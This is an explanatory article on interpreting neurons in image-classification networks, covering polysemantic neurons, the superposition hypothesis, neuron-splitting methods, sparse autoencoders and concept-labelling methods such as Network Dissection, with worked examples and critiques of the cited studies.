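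This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out that the neuron responds mainly to a shared layout and slightly more when whiskers are present. The optimisation would add whiskers in that case too. A researcher could check by measuring the neuron's response to two discs and a bar drawn without fur or metal, and to whiskers and fur with the eyes covered. Olah and colleagues don't report such a test for 4e:55.

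### A turtle with goggles

Four years earlier, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had described similar mixtures in a variant of AlexNet. The last three layers of that network are fully connected, so each neuron in them receives input from the whole image. The first two of these layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the third has one neuron per class.

To find the different things a hidden neuron responds to, the researchers used this procedure:

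1. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 1,000 that activated the neuron most.
2. For each photograph, they recorded the activations of all the neurons in the same layer. They compressed each record to 50 numbers and then to a point on a flat map, where similar photographs lie close together.
3. They divided the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started the optimisation from this average.

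In the hidden fully connected layers, unlike in the class neurons, different clusters often led to the same picture. For one neuron, the optimisation repeatedly produced something like a turtle wearing goggles, even when it started from an average of human faces or cars. For another, it produced the same yellow dog whether it started from a photocopier or a truck.

The 15 photographs that most activated the turtle neuron included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggests the concept "something underwater". But the larger set of 1,000 also included bells, human faces and trucks.

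The researchers then used two methods to find which pixels caused the activation. One produced images too noisy to interpret. The other highlighted the outlines of turtles, divers, bells, heads and car wheels, so the neuron might respond to a circular outline that vaguely resembles goggles. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was the explanation or the neuron really did respond to a mixture of concepts. They also suggested that the neuron might be interpretable only in combination with others.

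The turtle neuron is weaker evidence of unrelated meanings than 4e:55. If it had separate triggers for turtles and cars, one might expect optimisation that started from a car to end at a car. Separate triggers are still possible, because a strong trigger can draw the optimisation away from a weaker one, but a single shared shape would explain the result just as well.

### Three features in two neurons

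Olah and colleagues think training produces a neuron for both cats and cars because the network has more features to store than it has neurons. According to their superposition hypothesis, the network fits them in by spreading each feature over several neurons.

In an invented example, two neurons, A and B, have to represent three features: cat, car and boat. Activations can't be negative, so both neurons have a resting activation of 1 to leave room for decreases. The table gives the changes from that level.

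| What the image shows | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.87 | +0.50 |
| Car | −0.87 | +0.50 |
| Boat | 0 | −1.00 |

The top images of neuron B would be an even mixture of cats and cars. A researcher who studied only this neuron would not find a property that unites them, because there isn't one. Neuron A carries the information that distinguishes cats from cars.

A neuron in the next layer can recover the cat feature by using the cat's own pattern as its weights:

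$$\text{cat score} = 0.87\,\Delta a_A + 0.50\,\Delta a_B$$

Here $\Delta a_A$ and $\Delta a_B$ are the changes in the table. A cat gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A car gives −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and a boat also gives −0.5. These unwanted negative scores are called interference. They are harmless here because a neuron outputs zero when its total is negative. The same calculation works for cars and boats, so two neurons can represent all three features perfectly if only one is present at a time.

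If a cat and a car are both present, the changes add up to 0 for neuron A and +1 for neuron B. The cat and car scores are then both 0.5, so each feature appears at half strength. If all three features are present, the changes cancel out and the network detects none of them.

How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of images, two or more appear together in about 3 images out of 10,000. If each appears in half of all images, the scores are wrong for half of all images. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition requires that the features be sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input, and that the network can tolerate some error.

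Experiments with small networks support this. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons shifted from representing one feature to representing several as the features became rarer. Both kinds of neuron could exist in the same network.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off as competition for a limited capacity. Each feature receives between zero and one dimension, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions available. In the cat, car and boat example, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. In the study, though, many features got either a whole dimension or nothing, depending on how much they helped to reduce the error. A network with too few neurons may therefore drop the less useful features instead of having them share dimensions.

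Large layers have much more room for features. Olah and colleagues point out that a space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, two random directions typically interfere by about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example. The interference from many features can still add up if they are all present at once.

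### A car feature among dog neurons

The best evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 comes from the car neuron in layer 4c, which responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that this neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of feeding another car neuron.

This is evidence against the simple explanation that polysemantic neurons arise because the network can't distinguish the two things. Layer 4c already had a neuron for cars alone, and the mixing came afterwards. Olah and colleagues suggest that the arrangement saves neurons. The network needs many dog neurons because so many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and those neurons are little used when the photograph shows a car. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can determine which is present.

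This is only one circuit, though, and the claim that it saves neurons is an interpretation. Confirming it would require showing that later layers recover separate scores for cars and dogs, and that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues report neither measurement. Photographs of dogs looking out of car windows would make a good test, since the network should make more errors on them if the interpretation is right.

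### Mixed responses without superposition

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, explains that some neurons must represent several features if there are more features than neurons, but that neurons can also do so when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

For example, if we remove the boat, a cat could change the two neurons by (+0.71, +0.71) and a car by (+0.71, −0.71). Neuron A would then respond equally to cats and cars, so it would look polysemantic. But the two patterns are at right angles, since 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so they don't interfere, and there are as many neurons as features.

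Each neuron separately sets negative totals to zero, so two features can interfere with each other if they share a neuron, but not if each has its own. This makes training less likely to produce features that lie at an angle to the neurons, but it doesn't rule them out.

Chance is another possible cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random weights at the start of training can favour the same neuron for two features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep both features in that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and observed it in trained ones. Chance could also explain the car circuit, if the initial weights happened to connect the car neuron to several neurons that later became dog detectors.

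The review also requires that evidence for superposition show features whose directions aren't at right angles and that a stated procedure can recover. To show that a layer holds more features than neurons, researchers must recover more features than the layer has neurons. A list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show this, even if many of the neurons have several labels.

Another possibility is that the neuron has a single meaning. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) describes neuron 271 of a ResNet-50, which responds to toy windmills and to dogs. It seems to respond to a triangular shape found in the windmills' blades and the dogs' ears. Another neuron seems to respond to lines that spread out from a centre. Neither concept has an everyday name, so a researcher who labels photographs by the objects in them could easily miss both.

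Olah and colleagues were similarly puzzled at first by neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. This combination turned out to be useful for finding the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The visualizations of 4e:55 show three separate kinds of item, which makes a hidden common property less likely, but the windmill example is a reason to test for one.

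### Sorting photographs by their causes

If a neuron has separate triggers, different earlier neurons should activate it in each case. *PURE* relies on this assumption and sorts a neuron's top images by which earlier neurons caused the response instead of by what the images look like.

An invented neuron has three inputs: a whisker detector with weight 0.6, a headlight detector with weight 0.8 and a detector of shiny curves with weight 0.4. Its constant is −0.2. A photograph of a cat activates the three detectors at 5, 0 and 1, so the neuron's activation is 3.0 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.2. A photograph of a car activates them at 0, 4 and 2, so the neuron's activation is 0 + 3.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.8. The two activations are similar, but the contributions behind them, (3.0, 0, 0.4) and (0, 3.2, 0.8), are very different.

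Dreyer and colleagues calculate the contribution of earlier neuron $i$ to the activation of neuron $k$ as

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

An earlier neuron's contribution to neuron $k$ is its activation multiplied by the rate at which neuron $k$ responds to it. The method lists these contributions for each of neuron $k$'s top 100 images, then divides the lists into two clusters. Each cluster counts as a "virtual" neuron with one meaning, though the network itself doesn't change. For a new photograph, the method computes the same list and finds the closer cluster.

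They applied this to the penultimate layers of ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers, all trained on ImageNet. Some of the pairs they separated are as unrelated as cats and cars. One neuron responds to mazes and hairy dogs, another to printed letters and orcas, and a third to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog.

To judge the results, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, then used CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions, to measure how similar the crops were. Good clusters should contain similar crops and differ from each other. Clusters based on contributions did better on this measure than clusters based on the activations of the whole layer. The activations depend on everything in the photograph, so for a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, they also vary with any aeroplanes or boats in the scene, which the contributions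 largely leave out.

By CLIP's measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer are polysemantic, each responding to clearly different groups of images, while most seemed to have one meaning.

The count is uncertain for two reasons. Two clusters can't properly describe a neuron with three meanings, and the researchers found some neurons that appear to have three. CLIP's groupings can also mislead. It separates neuron 271's windmills from its dogs because it compares whole objects, not the triangles that seem to activate the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether such images should be separated at all if the network treats them as the same.

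### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) go further and replace the neuron with several real ones. They collect the image positions that activate it most and, at each position, multiply each of the neuron's inputs by its weight to get that input's contribution. They then scale each position's vector of contributions to the same length, so that only the pattern matters, and cluster the vectors. The clustering method sets the number of groups automatically and can leave out images that don't fit any group.

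For each group, they average the lists of contributions and call the result $r$. They then divide each of the neuron's incoming weights between the new parts. With two parts, the weight from earlier neuron $j$ goes entirely to part 1 if

$$\rho\,\lvert r_j^{(1)}\rvert > \lvert r_j^{(2)}\rvert$$

and entirely to part 2 if the reverse holds. If neither part wins clearly, each gets half. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how clear the win must be. The method tries 20 values and keeps the one for which each part responds most to its own group and least to the others.

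With $\rho = 0.5$, the invented neuron's whisker weight goes to the cat part and its headlight weight to the car part. Shiny curves have a scaled contribution of 0.24 for the car and 0.13 for the cat. Because 0.13 is more than half of 0.24, the two parts share the shiny-curve weight. They also share the constant, in proportion to the average fraction of the weights each has received.

| | Original neuron | Cat part | Car part |
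|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from whiskers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weight from headlights | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight from shiny curves | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total for the cat photograph | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Total for the car photograph | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

In every row, the two parts add up to the original. DUNE makes the separate causes visible, but it adds the parts together again before the step that replaces negative totals with zero. The later layers therefore receive only the sum, which is the same number as before for any image, so the network's output doesn't change.

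Because the parts are real neurons, researchers can alter one without altering the others. Bağcı and colleagues did this in a system that captions photographs. They suppressed the parts that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as whether the picture contains a cake. This kept more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing whole neurons did, at several levels of success in removing the target object.

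DUNE works on layers that compute simple weighted sums at each position, and it hasn't yet been extended to every component of a modern network. It also treats each neuron separately, so if a car feature is spread over many dog neurons, as in InceptionV1, DUNE might produce a car part for each neuron rather than a single car feature.

### Learning a larger set of directions

A sparse autoencoder starts from the whole layer instead. It is a second, small network that learns to describe the activations of the first as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. If $x$ is the list of all the activations in a layer at one position of the image, the autoencoder approximates it as

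$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons. The number $f_i(x)$ gives the strength of that pattern in the image, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

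The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so each image uses only a few directions. In the earlier two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would find three directions, one each for cats, cars and boats.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders of this kind on five early layers of the network, up to 3b. Each autoencoder had between two and eight times as many directions as its layer had neurons. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favoring those with strong activations because most positions are uninteresting background. The training used a total of 5 billion sets of activations.

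One neuron in 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three directions. Two of these each responded to one orientation, but the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third direction was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the mixed direction became weaker and the other two became stronger. The autoencoders also found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers.

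This fits the superposition hypothesis, but the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The researcher also chooses the number of directions, so finding more directions than neurons doesn't show that the network uses that many features. Gorton calls the study a very early report and doesn't claim to have tested the pattern systematically. The study also stops well before layer 4e, so it doesn't cover the cat and car neuron.

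*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse coding and lists several known problems. Some of the directions an autoencoder learns never become active, some duplicate others, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. The autoencoder also reconstructs the network's activations only approximately, so a network that runs on the reconstruction can lose accuracy.

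Bağcı and colleagues measured this loss on DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled photographs. A classifier was right 84.3 per cent of the time when given the network's original activations, and between 77.6 and 84.3 per cent of the time when given reconstructions from different sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder that kept almost all the accuracy had directions whose top images were less coherent than those of the original neurons. The original neurons scored 36.2 for coherence, the best autoencoder 56.9, and DUNE 64.9 with no loss of accuracy.

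The coherence score relies on DINOv2's measure of similarity, which may favor a method that groups images by what happens inside DINOv2. When three other AI models evaluated the images, DUNE came second to an older technique that lowers accuracy by about 6 points. DUNE narrowly came first on a measure of how well one description predicts a neuron's activation across all the images, scoring 34.1 against 33.0 for the best autoencoder. Since DINOv2 isn't a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, the figures may differ for networks such as InceptionV1.

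### Scoring how mixed a neuron is

All of these methods would benefit from a reliable way to find polysemantic neurons in the first place. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for this. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron, describe each patch with CLIP, and divide the patches into two to five clusters. The score has three components:

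- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, it compares the average distance $a$ to patches in the same cluster with the average distance $b$ to those in the nearest other cluster, using $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the photographs.
- $D$ measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the best and the second-best match among 1,602 short descriptions.

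Any of these can be above zero by accident, so Gupta and Kumar compare each with the values from 20 randomised versions of the data. For example, they shuffle the cluster assignments to find out how well random clusters would match the labels. They convert the difference from the random average into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiply the three results:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

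A neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³, or 0.125. A high score requires all three to be well above chance.

They computed the index for the last two blocks of layers in a ResNet-50, using photographs from a smaller version of ImageNet. Scores were higher in the last block. In their table, a neuron from that block scores higher than randomised data 98.7 per cent of the time, but in the text the figure is 59.9 per cent.

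The calibration of $S$ has a more basic fault. Gupta and Kumar create random data by rotating all the CLIP descriptions together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters stay exactly as separate as before, so the comparison can't show how much separation would arise by chance. $D$ has a weakness too, because two clusters can both score highly for the same name.

A neuron can also score above chance without having unrelated meanings. A neuron for dog faces, for example, can have one cluster of terriers and another of poodles, which match the class labels well. The results of Dreyer and colleagues suggest that only a few hundred neurons are polysemantic, but almost every neuron might score higher than the randomised data in this way. The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only about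 0.42.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters affect the neuron's activation. They chose ten high-scoring neurons from the last block, found the patch of a photograph that activated each one most, and pasted another patch over it. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from another of the neuron's clusters lowered it, as did a patch chosen for an unrelated neuron. Pasting the matching patch elsewhere in the photograph barely changed the activation at the original position.

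They take this as proof that the clusters cause the response. But if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, replacing a cat with a car should leave it active, so the drop for patches from another cluster is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The pasted patch may have lacked surroundings that are also needed to activate the neuron, or one cluster may activate it much less than the other. A clearer test would show each kind of patch on a plain background, where a neuron with two separate triggers should respond strongly to both.

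## Faces, snow and water: detectors for things the network was never asked to name

Neuron 151 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network responds to faces, although the network was trained on ImageNet, which has no class for faces. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied the neuron in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, using a program that displays a network's activations live while someone moves in front of a webcam.

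The nine training patches that most strongly activate the neuron all show human faces. In the live display, it also responded to a cat's face, and a photograph of lions activated it too. The response persisted when the face's size, pose, lighting or surroundings changed. The top patches alone would have suggested that the neuron detects only people.

Yosinski and colleagues say that ImageNet has no face class but does have many photographs with faces in them, so the network had plenty of examples of faces to learn from. They also say that the network learns to identify faces and text "simply because they represent useful partial information" for the later decision. This is plausible, since a cat's face helps to identify its breed, and a human face presumably helps with sunglasses, wigs and bow ties. But they didn't remove the neuron to see which classes the network then recognized less well,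 so this is a proposed explanation rather than a result.

It also can't be the whole explanation for face neurons in general. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) had already described a face neuron in a network trained without labels, which had no classes that detecting faces could help it recognise. The 48 test images that activated the neuron most showed faces, and so did an image optimised to activate it.

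Other neurons in the 2015 network respond to text, flowers, fruit and shoulders. One responds mainly to dog faces but also to flowers printed on a blanket, although none of the nine images that activate it most contains a flower. Yosinski and colleagues added that some features don't correspond to natural parts, so the network may divide up the world differently than people do.

### Networks that name only places

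The effect is easier to study in networks that learn to name places, because none of their object detectors corresponds to a training label. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported detectors for objects in a network trained only to recognise kinds of scene. Its explanation is that scenes consist of objects, so the network learns to detect the objects that help to tell one scene from another. Several neurons often respond to the same kind of object, each to a different appearance of it.

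The explanation also implies, as the paper acknowledges, that only objects informative for the task should get detectors. An object equally common in every type of room would not help a network classify rooms, so the network should not develop a detector for it.

A few striking neurons can't show how common such detectors are. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic method that compares every neuron in a layer with a long list of concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The method relied on photographs whose regions people had marked and named by hand. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead used a segmentation network, a program that predicts which pixels belong to which concept.

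They studied VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. The method has four steps:

1. Run photographs that the network hasn't seen in training through it and record the neuron's grid of activations for each. In the last convolutional layer the grid is 14 by 14, so the method enlarges it to the size of the photograph by interpolating between positions.
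2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at 1 per cent of all positions in all the photographs. The positions above it are the neuron's active region.
3. Use the segmentation network to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears.
4. Score the overlap between the active region and each concept, and label the neuron with the concept that scores highest.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

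$$\text{IoU}(k,c) = \frac{|M_k \cap S_c|}{|M_k \cup S_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of positions where neuron $k$ is active, and $S_c$ is the set where concept $c$ appears. The numerator counts the positions in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no positions.

Suppose a neuron is active at 10 positions. Snow covers 14 positions, including 6 of the active ones, so the union is 10 + 14 − 6 = 18 and the score is 6/18, or 0.33. Mountains cover 30 positions, including 8 of the active ones, so their score is 8/32, or 0.25. The neuron's label is therefore "snow", even though more of its active region lies on mountains. Dividing by the union penalises broad concepts. Without this division, a concept such as "outdoors" would score highest for almost any neuron that responds to something outdoors.

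In the last convolutional layer, the 512 neurons matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures count each concept once, even if several neurons matched it. More than one neuron matched "aeroplane", for example, so more than 51 neurons matched an object. Two layers earlier, the neurons matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

Neuron 150 is labelled "aeroplane", with an IoU of 0.09. The network's training labels include airfields, hangars and runways, but not aeroplanes, and photographs of those places don't always contain an aeroplane. Bau and colleagues tested the neuron on ImageNet, which has two aeroplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a photograph as an aeroplane if the neuron's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule was right 85.6 per cent of the time, with aeroplanes and everything else weighted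 equally, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the neuron's response is associated with aeroplanes and not just with airports, but it doesn't show that most photographs that activate the neuron contain aeroplanes. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so the two aeroplane classes have 100 and the other classes have 49,900. If the rule is wrong equally often in both groups, the neuron exceeds the threshold for about 86 aeroplane photographs and about 7,200 others. The two error rates may well differ, and a higher threshold would exclude more of the other photographs, but "aeroplane" may still be an incomplete description of what activates the neuron.

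### Removing the snow neuron

To find out how the network uses such neurons, Bau and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how well it could still tell each kind of place from the others. For ski resorts, the four neurons whose removal reduced this ability the most were labeled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow neuron alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. Accuracy starts at 81.4 per cent, so it falls to somewhere between 71 and 74, depending on whether they mean percentage points or a proportion. Since guessing scores 50, this one neuron accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of what the network can do above chance. The paper gives these results for removing several neurons together:

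| Neurons left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 places (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except snow, mountain, house and tree | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns measure different tasks. The first is deciding whether an image shows a ski resort, and the second is choosing among all 365 places.

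Removing the 20 neurons most important for recognising ski resorts leaves the network barely able to recognise them, but hardly changes its overall accuracy. If only those 20 are kept, the network recognises ski resorts almost as well as before and is nearly useless for most other places. The researchers ranked the neurons on training photographs and measured the damage on others, so the choice of photographs for the ranking doesn't explain the result. Other classes showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the 20 most important neurons for each of the 365 classes in turn, accuracy on that class fell to an average of 53.0 per cent.

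The most important neurons for a class also matter to other classes. Neurons that ranked among the top four for many classes matched concepts better than those that mattered to one class or none. Zhou and colleagues found a compatible result in the AlexNet with the bed neuron, where a good match with a concept went with larger losses in the worst-hit class, but the link was weaker than for neurons tuned to a particular class. They took this to mean that neurons for concepts spread their contribution over many classes. Snow, for example, helps in recognising any snowy place.

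The ablation doesn't show whether "snow" is the right name for the neuron, which might respond to any smooth white surface. Images of white sand and bed sheets would be a fair test.

Bau and colleagues also made adversarial changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and those for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in places where the photograph contained none of these. Across 1,000 photographs altered in this way, the neurons that changed most were those that mattered to the original class or the wrong one. The labels therefore describe how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs, and in an image made to mislead the network, a neuron's activation may not indicate whether the object is present.

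### Water that isn't blue

Network Dissection gives each neuron the best-matching label from a list. That label will be misleading if the neuron responds to several concepts on the list, or to something narrower than any of them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the same 365 kinds of place, using 1,105 concepts that people had marked in photographs. They counted a neuron as active at the 0.5 per cent of positions where its activation was highest.

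The best single label for neuron 483 is "water", with an IoU of 0.14. "Water OR river" scores 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16. The neuron therefore seems to respond more to green, brown or grey water than to blue water.

"NOT blue" scores only 0.004 by itself, because nearly everything is not blue. It helps when combined with other concepts because it removes blue regions, where the neuron is mostly inactive, from the label. The table shows how this works for an invented neuron active at 100 positions.

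| Label | Positions it covers | Active positions among them | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 280 | 47 | 333 | 0.141 |
| Water OR river | 300 | 52 | 348 | 0.149 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 270 | 51 | 319 | 0.160 |

Excluding blue removes 30 positions from the label, and the neuron is active at only one of them. This shrinks the union much more than the overlap, so the score rises.

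"OR river" may reflect the labels more than the neuron. A river is water, but someone labeling a photograph may have used either word, and joining the two corrects for that inconsistency. "NOT blue" is more informative because it adds a property that isn't part of the meaning of "water".

Another figure in the paper gives a score of 0.13 for the same neuron and formula. This is lower than the 0.14 for "water" alone, so the scores in the two figures probably come from different calculations. The scores rise by only 0.01 from one label to the next, so this discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the improvement in score alone.

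### Searching for a formula

There are more than a billion ways to choose three concepts in order from 1,105, before counting the ways to join them. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. It scores every concept alone and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of the ten to every concept, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best, repeating this step until the formulas reach a maximum length, usually ten concepts.

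The search can miss the best formula if its first part doesn't score well enough to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes an algorithm that always finds the best one. It also notes that these methods usually add one concept at a time, which can't produce a formula made of two separate pairs, such as "(snow AND house) OR (sand AND tent)".

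Over the whole layer, the average IoU rose 68 per cent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this increase is automatic, because adding longer formulas to an exhaustive search can never lower the best score, even for a neuron that responds at random. Scoring each formula on photographs not used in the search would show how much of the gain is real.

Individual cases are more persuasive than the average. When limited to one concept, the label for neuron 106 is "bullring", which scores 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes pitches, baseball fields and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields. So the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

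Single labels also make neurons look more alike than they are. Fifteen neurons in the layer had the label "pool table" and twelve had "house". Only 42 per cent of the single labels belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97 per cent of the formulas with up to three concepts. Some of this difference is inevitable, because there are many more possible formulas than single labels.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 40 were polysemantic and that 88 had a meaningful concept. Of those 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". Ten responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. For example, one has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails.

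### Predicting mistakes from the labels

If the formulas are accurate, they should help to predict when the network will be wrong. In the first of two tests of this, Mu and Andreas measured how often the network gave the right answer on photographs that activated each neuron. The network tended to be right more often when the neuron had a higher IoU score, but the correlation was a weak 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between neurons. It could also arise because clear, typical photographs are easier both to classify and to describe.

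In the second, more specific test, they found the neurons with the largest weights to a class and used the neurons' formulas to decide how to edit a photograph. Neuron 483 is one of the main contributors to "swimming hole", a natural pool for bathing. If it responds more strongly to water that isn't blue, then making the water blue should weaken the evidence for that class. When they turned the water blue in a photograph that the network had classified correctly, the network classified it as "grotto" instead. Two other networks, an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, made the same mistake, and a DenseNet-161 classified it as "hot spring".

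This supports the formula, because few people would have guessed from the label "water" that blue water would be a problem. Several networks make the same error, which suggests that the cause is the photographs they all learned from, where swimming holes presumably have green or brown water. The evidence is still indirect, because recolouring the water affects many neurons. Showing that 483 is responsible would require holding its activation fixed while changing the colour.

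Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's output to "clean room". The other three networks gave "alcove", "igloo" and "corridor", so this flaw seems specific to the ResNet-18. If the pasted picture was too small, the ResNet-18's output did not change. These individual examples show that the formulas can predict errors, but not how often they do.

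### Is an overlap of 0.16 too low?

A neuron can be closely related to water and still score only 0.16 out of 1, because the highest possible score is well below 1 for most concepts. The method makes every neuron active at exactly 0.5 per cent of positions. If a concept covers 2 per cent of positions, the score can't exceed 0.5/2, or 0.25, even if the neuron is active only where the concept is present.

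For the same reason, a score of 0.16 can mean very different things. If water that isn't blue covers about 3 per cent of the photographs' area, a score of 0.16 means that nearly all of the neuron's active region lies on such water. If it covers 0.5 per cent, the same score means that only 28 per cent of the active region does. Reporting this percentage together with the share of the concept that activates the neuron would be more informative.

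A coarse grid of activations lowers the scores further because it can't follow the outline of an object, however well the neuron detects it. In the study with the aeroplane neuron, errors in the segmentation network also caused part of the disagreement, since its average IoU for objects was only 23.4 per cent. The aeroplane neuron scored 0.09 and still did well as a detector on new photographs. A low score therefore does little to rule out a label or to support it.

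The limited vocabulary is a more serious problem. Nobody had marked vertical rails in the photographs, so the search could only list three things that have them, and a person had to recognise what they share. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that an explanation can't include a feature that wasn't marked in the photographs. Longer formulas don't solve this, because they only combine the same concepts. The method also always produces a best label, even when the neuron's true concept isn't on the list. Open-vocabulary methods generate their own descriptions instead of using a fixed list, but they have other problems.

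### A network trained on a child's view

The place-sorting networks were all trained with labels, so Bau and colleagues also examined a network that learned without labels to generate pictures of kitchens. In one of its middle layers, 19 neurons matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. Object neurons can therefore develop without labels for hundreds of places.

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, studied a network trained with a more natural kind of guidance. It learned from about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training data contained 600,285 frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks addressed to the child, and the network learned to match each frame with the words spoken at that moment. They asked whether it had neurons for things that no one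 had named.

They labelled the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, a tool that runs the network on a set of photographs, records each neuron's activation for each photograph, and uses CLIP to score how well each photograph fits each of 30,427 words. A neuron's label is the word whose scores best match that neuron's activations. For example, if photographs of rugs activate a neuron strongly and photographs of hammers don't, the scores for "rug" will match its activations well.

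Some of the labels, such as "rug" and "calculator", didn't appear in the transcripts. To check the labels, Ke and colleagues showed the network four photographs, only one of which contained the named object, and chose the one that activated the labelled neuron most. This method picked the right photograph 76.81 per cent of the time for objects outside the vocabulary, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For objects within the vocabulary, it was right 79.50 per cent of the time, while matching photographs to words the way the network had learned to was right 36.18 per cent of the time.

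The accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. The photographs used to label the neurons came from the same collection as the test, so the researchers may have selected neurons that happened to suit those photographs. The test also includes only objects for which they had found a neuron, slightly less than half of the 200 kinds in the collection. Even a version of the network with random weights in its convolutional layers had neurons with labels for about 28 per cent of the 200 kinds. The label "calculator" is therefore only weak evidence that a neuron detects calculators until the neuron passes the test.

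"Outside the vocabulary" is also a loose description, because the list includes "ceiling fan" and "golf ball" even though the network learned the words "fan" and "ball". Rugs, calculators and staplers are better examples.

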